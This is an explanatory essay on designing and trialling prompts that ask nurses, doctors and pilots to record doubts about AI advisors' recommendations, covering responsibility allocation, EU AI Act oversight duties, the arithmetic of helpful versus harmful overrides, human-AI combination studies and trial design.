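Each doubt needs one named person to answer it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that a common theme in doctors' comments was that the problem belonged to another physician. Software can allow that answer, as long as it sends the doubt to the other physician and keeps the first physician responsible until the second accepts it. If nobody responds by the deadline, the doubt should go to someone more senior.

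The doctor should answer for how they handled the doubt, whatever the outcome. In the Belgian study, 22 of the scale's 31 alarms were false, so a careful doctor will often decide to carry on. If the hospital blames doctors whenever they carry on and the outcome is bad, they will start cancelling treatments at the first sign of unease. A short record such as "repeated the kidney test, normal, gave the dose" protects a doctor who checked. The hospital is responsible for getting the doubt to someone with the time and authority to act on it.

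Telling doctors that they are responsible may not be enough. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 Chinese physicians to four groups and analysed data from 96, with 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise any diagnosis that differed from the AI's. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally, and a third saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group saw no statement about responsibility.

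| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% |

Physicians who got reminders at the point of disagreement made about 1.25 more correct diagnoses out of ten than those who got no statement (p = 0.004). A statement of full responsibility made no difference. A statement of equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, although the drop could be chance (p = 0.07), and physicians' confidence matched their accuracy less well. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, so the reminder may have helped the second group tell good advice from bad.

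The trial was small, and the physicians knew what responsibility they had. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they warn that reminders of responsibility may lose their effect as people tire of them. Still, the result suggests that when a nurse's recorded doubt conflicts with the recommendation, the advisor can usefully show the doctor both, name the doctor as the person deciding, and ask for a response. It can omit the reminder when everyone agrees.

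### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

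Article 14 does not require an advisor to ask for doubts, so designers who want to hear them will have to go beyond what it requires. A system with a clear override button could meet the duty to allow overrides even if a nurse who feels uneasy, but not sure enough to override, has no way to say so.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and employers must tell workers before introducing a high-risk system. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. That is too short to learn much about rare errors, so a hospital may want to keep records of doubts for longer, within the limits of data protection law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational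 chart does not prove oversight. It lists as proof a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment screening and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, includes medical devices in this second group, so the later date will apply to many clinical AI advisors.

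A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation covers AI safety components in aviation indirectly, by requiring the authorities that write aviation rules to take the high-risk requirements into account.

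## Testing whether the prompts improve outcomes or add noise

A prompt for doubts can help only if it sometimes leads operators to override the advisor, and some of the recommendations they override will be right. Suppose a hospital's advisor makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A prompt leads operators to correct 30 of the 100 errors, but also to replace 45 of the 900 right recommendations with something worse. The hospital then makes 15 more wrong decisions than if everyone had followed the advisor.

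These operators had some ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, since they overrode 30% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones. Their overrides still did harm overall because right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by nine to one.

### The break-even ratio

Doubt prompts face the same break-even condition as routine counterarguments. Let a be the share of recommendations that are right. Let u be the share of wrong recommendations that operators correct because of the prompt, and h the share of right ones that they spoil because of it. The prompt changes the share of right decisions by

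(1 − a) × u − a × h,

which is positive only if

u / h > a / (1 − a).

| Advisor's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 | Break-even ratio | Right recommendations operators can spoil before losing the benefit of correcting 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 15 of 950 (1.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 3 of 990 (0.3%) |

An operator may reject a wrong drug and then pick another wrong one, so u includes only overrides that end in a right decision. Operators also override some recommendations without a prompt, so u and h include only the overrides that the prompt adds.

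The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If correcting an error prevents an amount of harm B, and spoiling a right recommendation causes an amount H, the condition becomes

u / h > a / (1 − a) × H / B.

Suppose the advisor recommends keeping patients on the ward, and missing a deterioration does three times as much harm as an unnecessary transfer. The break-even ratio at 90% accuracy then falls from 9 to 3. The operators in the first example had a ratio of 6, so their prompt would now reduce harm overall. Their 30 corrections would prevent as much harm as 90 unnecessary transfers cause, and they made only 45.

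The harm done by wrong decisions can also raise the ratio, for example if the usual override withholds a drug that most patients need. If the ratio falls below 1, even random overrides would help. The advisor is then making the wrong recommendation given those harms, and its designer should change the threshold at which it recommends a transfer.

If the advisor improved to 99% accuracy, operators who still corrected 30% of its errors and spoiled 5% of its right recommendations would fix 3 decisions and ruin about 50 in every 1,000. One remedy is to let a doubt trigger a quick check instead of an override. This follows from weighing true alarms against false ones, as net benefit does. Another is to ask for doubts only in cases where the advisor is weaker. If it is right 99% of the time overall but 85% of the time in the cases the hospital asks about, the ratio of right to wrong recommendations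 in those cases is 5.7.

A more accurate model may also make different kinds of mistakes. If most of its remaining mistakes involve facts that only the nurse knows, nurses may correct a larger share of them than before. Amin and colleagues point out that a standard benchmark measures the value of the AI's signal by itself, whereas an assistant's value depends on what the AI and the person know together. A hospital should therefore measure u and h again after each major change of model.

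### What to expect from combining people and AI

The largest body of evidence suggests that people often make a good advisor less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

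The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

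Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as Dr. Parker does.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no clear overall effect in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. But the losses reappear in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI that draws on almost entirely different studies. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The estimate of that loss is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers.

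In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. That fits a design in which the nurse reports what the record lacks and software weighs the evidence, although the comparison is exploratory and the experiments also differed in other ways. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 2,100 written cases, diagnoses combining the answers of people and AI systems were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different kinds of error.

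None of these averages isolates tasks in which people had private information, where a doubt prompt is most likely to help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI did not have the history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray.

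The patient's history made the radiologists more accurate. On average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, for most patients, it would be best to leave the decision to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

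"More accurate" here means closer to the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Still, the experiment shows that private information can be valuable even when people combine it badly with advice. A prompt that draws out the clinical history could help, but one that only makes radiologists stick more firmly to their reading of the image could make their assessments less accurate.

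### Choosing a design from one curve

A hospital can't run a trial of every possible design. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose measuring one curve and using it to predict the performance of many designs. The curve, V(x), is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing x, the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. An AI acting alone on the same estimate is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower than the AI's probability of being right, the AI should decide without the person.

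The researchers measured the curve with 1,501 lay people checking facts from Wikipedia. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on the AI's. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy the AI. The researchers then tested their predictions on new participants.

| Design | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
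| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

All the predictions from the first curve were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The paper also calculates that a statistical model combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's estimates would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the figure in the last row. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to collect doubts, because asking people for judgments that a machine could combine would have gained almost nothing in this setting.

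People in this setting had little information that the AI lacked, though. Both read the same sentence, and people's main advantage was being able to search the web. The radiologists with the clinical history had more to contribute, and a nurse at the bedside may have even more.

A hospital could adapt the method by measuring people's accuracy at each probability the AI shows them, with and without the doubt prompt. It would then use the prompt only where accuracy with it is higher than both accuracy without it and the AI's own accuracy. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI shows them. That assumption can fail when the person and the AI share much of their evidence, as they often do in hospitals, so the hospital would still need to test the design it chose.

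### Missing information or poor use of it

If operators given a doubt prompt do no better than the advisor alone, either they knew nothing useful or they used what they knew badly. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these explanations by comparing people with an imaginary, ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the operator's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and knows how often each answer is right in similar cases.

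Suppose an operator and an advisor each judge the same 1,000 patients and disagree on 200 of them. The advisor is right in 150 of those cases and the operator in the other 50.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 800 |
| Advisor alone (the baseline) | 900 |
| Ideal decision-maker (the benchmark) | 920 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the advisor only as often as the operator does | 900 |
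| Operator with the advisor | 880 |

The gap between 900 and 920 is the most that the operator's information could add. If it were close to zero, no training or interface could make the pair much better than the advisor alone. Guo and colleagues found this when they reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than people that their answers could add almost nothing.

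The operator falls 40 short of the benchmark. Half of that loss comes from following the advisor too rarely when the two disagree, since even an ideal decision-maker who followed it that rarely would get only 900. The other half comes from following it in the wrong cases, and trusting the advisor more would not fix that.

The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions. They had concluded that explanations didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

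A designer can apply the method to doubts by calculating the benchmark from the advisor's recommendations alone, and again with the recorded doubts added. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison on chest X-rays in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They found that radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models tested, and that each model added information to the reports.

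If the doubts don't raise the benchmark, they contain nothing new that anyone could use. If the benchmark rises but decisions don't improve, the doubts are useful but someone is weighing them badly. The researchers found a large loss of this kind in a test on deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and unaided people's judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%.

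The benchmark comes from a fitted model, so the designer should check it on new cases. A flexible model can overfit the old cases and make the benchmark look too high.

### Four arms

None of the experiments and trials above measured whether prompting people for doubts about an AI recommendation changed outcomes for patients or flights. The CONCERN trial measured deaths but did not include questions for nurses, and the sepsis and diagnosis experiments used written cases. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, so anyone planning one should search the trial registries first.

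A trial needs four arms to show what a doubt prompt does.

| Arm | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – |
| Recommendation only | No AI | Whether the advisor helps |
| Recommendation with a neutral pause | Recommendation only | The effect of extra time |
| Recommendation with the doubt prompt | Recommendation with a neutral pause | The effect of the question itself |

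Without the no-AI arm, a prompt could get credit for repairing damage the advisor caused. In one of the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI's mostly wrong advice cut people's accuracy by about 17 percentage points when no money was at stake and 11 when money was at stake. A prompt that recovered half of that loss would improve on the recommendation alone, but people would still do better with no AI.

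The pause matters because answering a question takes time, and that time alone may explain any improvement. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, a ten-second pause helped people with high trust, although nobody asked them about their doubts. If a pause works as well as a prompt, a hospital can use the pause and spare nurses the typing.

The pause has to come at the same point as the question. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried telling people that the AI was "thinking", and this did little. The length of the pause should match the time nurses take to answer the question. The researchers can record answer times in a pilot, then set each pause to a length drawn at random from them. A fixed ten seconds would be too long for nurses who press "nothing seems wrong" at once and too short for those who write a sentence.

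A study doesn't need a separate arm to test the advisor alone if the right answer is the same whatever the operator does, as with a diagnosis, because researchers can score the advisor's stored recommendations. This is harder for treatments, because nobody knows how a patient would have done on a dose they didn't get.

They should report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, because the average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI more often without changing their overall accuracy, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The trial's estimates of u and h also come from this split. Whoever decides whether a recommendation was right should not know which arm the case came from.

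### Planted errors

An advisor that is right 99% of the time makes so few errors that a trial may need tens of thousands of decisions to capture enough of them. Researchers can instead plant wrong recommendations, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. They then know which recommendations are wrong and can give every operator the same ones.

An error planted for a study may be easier to spot than a real one. A dose ten times too high stands out, while a real advisor is more likely to recommend a plausible dose based on an old kidney test. It is safer to reuse mistakes the advisor made on past patients, including the details that made them hard to notice.

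Planting errors also changes how common they are. Suppose half the recommendations in a simulation are wrong, and a prompt leads operators to correct 30% of those and spoil 5% of the right ones. Accuracy rises by 12.5 percentage points. The same prompt caused 15 extra wrong decisions per 1,000 in the example at the start of this section, where errors were rarer. The researchers should therefore use the simulation to estimate u and h, then put them into the formula with the advisor's real accuracy.

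Even that may be too optimistic, because people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Operators who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes in a simulation will also learn to be suspicious, so the simulation should include long runs of correct recommendations, even though that makes it slower and more expensive.

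On a real ward, researchers can safely plant an error only if software reveals it before anyone can act on it. Airport security systems do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tell screeners that the images were fake. The method is riskier when a nurse is about to give a drug, and staff who have seen several planted errors may mistake a real one for another test, so most hospitals are better off planting errors only in simulations.

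### Wards, crews and the size of the trial

Radiologists who read X-rays alone at home can each have their own random assignment. Agarwal and colleagues even had each radiologist work under all four conditions, and in part of the experiment radiologists reassessed the same patients after at least two weeks. The order of the conditions did not affect accuracy, but radiologists became faster as they got used to the interface.

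It is better to assign whole wards than individual nurses to each condition, because nurses on a ward share patients and talk to each other. If the advisor asks one nurse whether something seems wrong, the nurse on the next shift may start asking the same question without a prompt, which would make the prompt look less effective than it is. Switching a nurse between conditions has a similar problem, because the habit of asking may outlast a two-week gap, even if that is long enough to forget an X-ray.

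Pilots decide as a crew, so a simulator study should assign whole crews to work with or without the prompts. On regular flights, pilots change partners from trip to trip and take their habits with them, so an airline may have to assign whole bases. Since crashes are too rare to serve as an outcome, the trial could count how often crews correct a planted error in the simulator before a fixed altitude or deadline.

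Suppose a trial compares the doubt prompt with the neutral pause, and operators correct 30% of wrong recommendations after a pause. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong recommendations they need in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 354.

If the advisor is right 90% of the time, this takes about 3,540 decisions per arm. At 99% accuracy it takes about 35,400.

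These numbers hold only if every decision is independent, but decisions on the same ward tend to be alike. If each ward contributes 20 wrong recommendations and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The trial then needs about 690 wrong recommendations per arm, or 35 wards with 200 decisions each. Two arms would need 70 wards, close to the 74 units in the CONCERN trial, and all four would need 140. A hospital group could study all four arms in a simulator and use the wards only to compare the prompt with the pause.

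Even if this trial shows that the prompt helps operators catch errors, it might not show whether the prompt does more good than harm. At 90% accuracy, spoiling another 1.1% of right recommendations cancels out the benefit of correcting another 10% of errors. If operators normally spoil about 3%, and the correlation within wards is again 0.05, the margin of error for the change in spoiled recommendations is about 1.9 percentage points, so the trial could miss an increase large enough to cancel the benefit.

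Overall accuracy is even less sensitive, because the same ten-point improvement would raise it by at most one percentage point. The second stage of the fact-checking experiment collected 80,000 decisions, 16,000 for each design, and could reliably detect only differences of 1.4 points or more.

### Time, later tests and habituation

A prompt that improves decisions may still create too much work. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes adding the harm from wrong decisions to the effort of reconciling advice that contradicts the operator's own view. Whoever uses the method must decide how much effort is justified to avoid one wrong decision. If a hospital would have staff work through at most 50 disagreements to avoid one wrong decision, a prompt that creates 60 more disagreements and avoids one wrong decision is not worth using. The trial should record how much time everyone involved spends,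 including the pharmacist who takes the call, and how long the patient waits.

Researchers also need to follow what happens after the first decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice and then chooses what else to find out before acting. Advice affects what the person believes and what they look for next, so it can improve or worsen the final decision. A doubt prompt might similarly lead Parker to order a kidney test. If researchers score only the answer on the screen, they could conclude that the prompt spoiled a good recommendation because Parker postponed the dose, even if the test came back normal an hour later and the patient got the right dose.

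The researchers should therefore score both the first answer and the treatment the patient finally received. They should also count all tests, scans and referrals in every arm over a fixed period, such as 30 days. Some of the extra tests will find harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests, and the researchers should count these follow-up tests against the prompt. If the prompt improves outcomes only by increasing testing, the hospital should ask whether automatically ordering the test for certain patients would bring the same benefit.

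A prompt may work well for a week and then lose its effect as operators get used to it. The trial should therefore run for at least several months and report u and h for each month. A six-month average could combine a large benefit in the first month with none in the last, and a hospital that adopts the prompt permanently will mostly see results like the last month's.

Results from the first weeks can also exaggerate how much a prompt slows people down, because they speed up with practice. If the hospital removed the prompt from a random half of the wards at the end of the trial, it would see whether staff still need it. If they correct as many errors without it, the hospital could use the prompt for training and then turn it off.

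### Measures that mislead

Hospitals can easily collect figures that make a useless prompt look successful. In the example at the start of the section, the prompt added 75 overrides per 1,000 decisions. A manager could present this increase as proof that staff are thinking for themselves, even though the added overrides could be all corrections, all mistakes or a mix of both.

| Misleading measure | Why it misleads | What to report instead |
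|---|---|---|
| Number of doubts raised | A leading question produces more doubts whether or not anything is wrong. | The share of wrong recommendations that drew a doubt, and the share of right ones |
| Override rate | It adds corrections and mistakes together. | Corrected errors and spoiled recommendations, each weighted by the harm involved |
| User satisfaction | People often dislike the interfaces that reduce their errors most. | Patient outcomes and staff time, with satisfaction as a separate result |
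| Agreement with the advisor | It rises when operators defer to the advisor, and also when the advisor copies the operator. | Who was right when they disagreed, using answers that each recorded before seeing the other's |

Satisfaction is still worth reporting because staff who hate a prompt will find ways around it, but satisfaction can't show whether the prompt works. Agreement can also be a useful warning sign if it rises over the months while accuracy stays the same.

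The researchers should choose and publish their main measure before the trial starts. They should also say in advance what result would lead the hospital to remove the prompt, since staff who have spent a year building one will be reluctant to conclude that it adds only noise.
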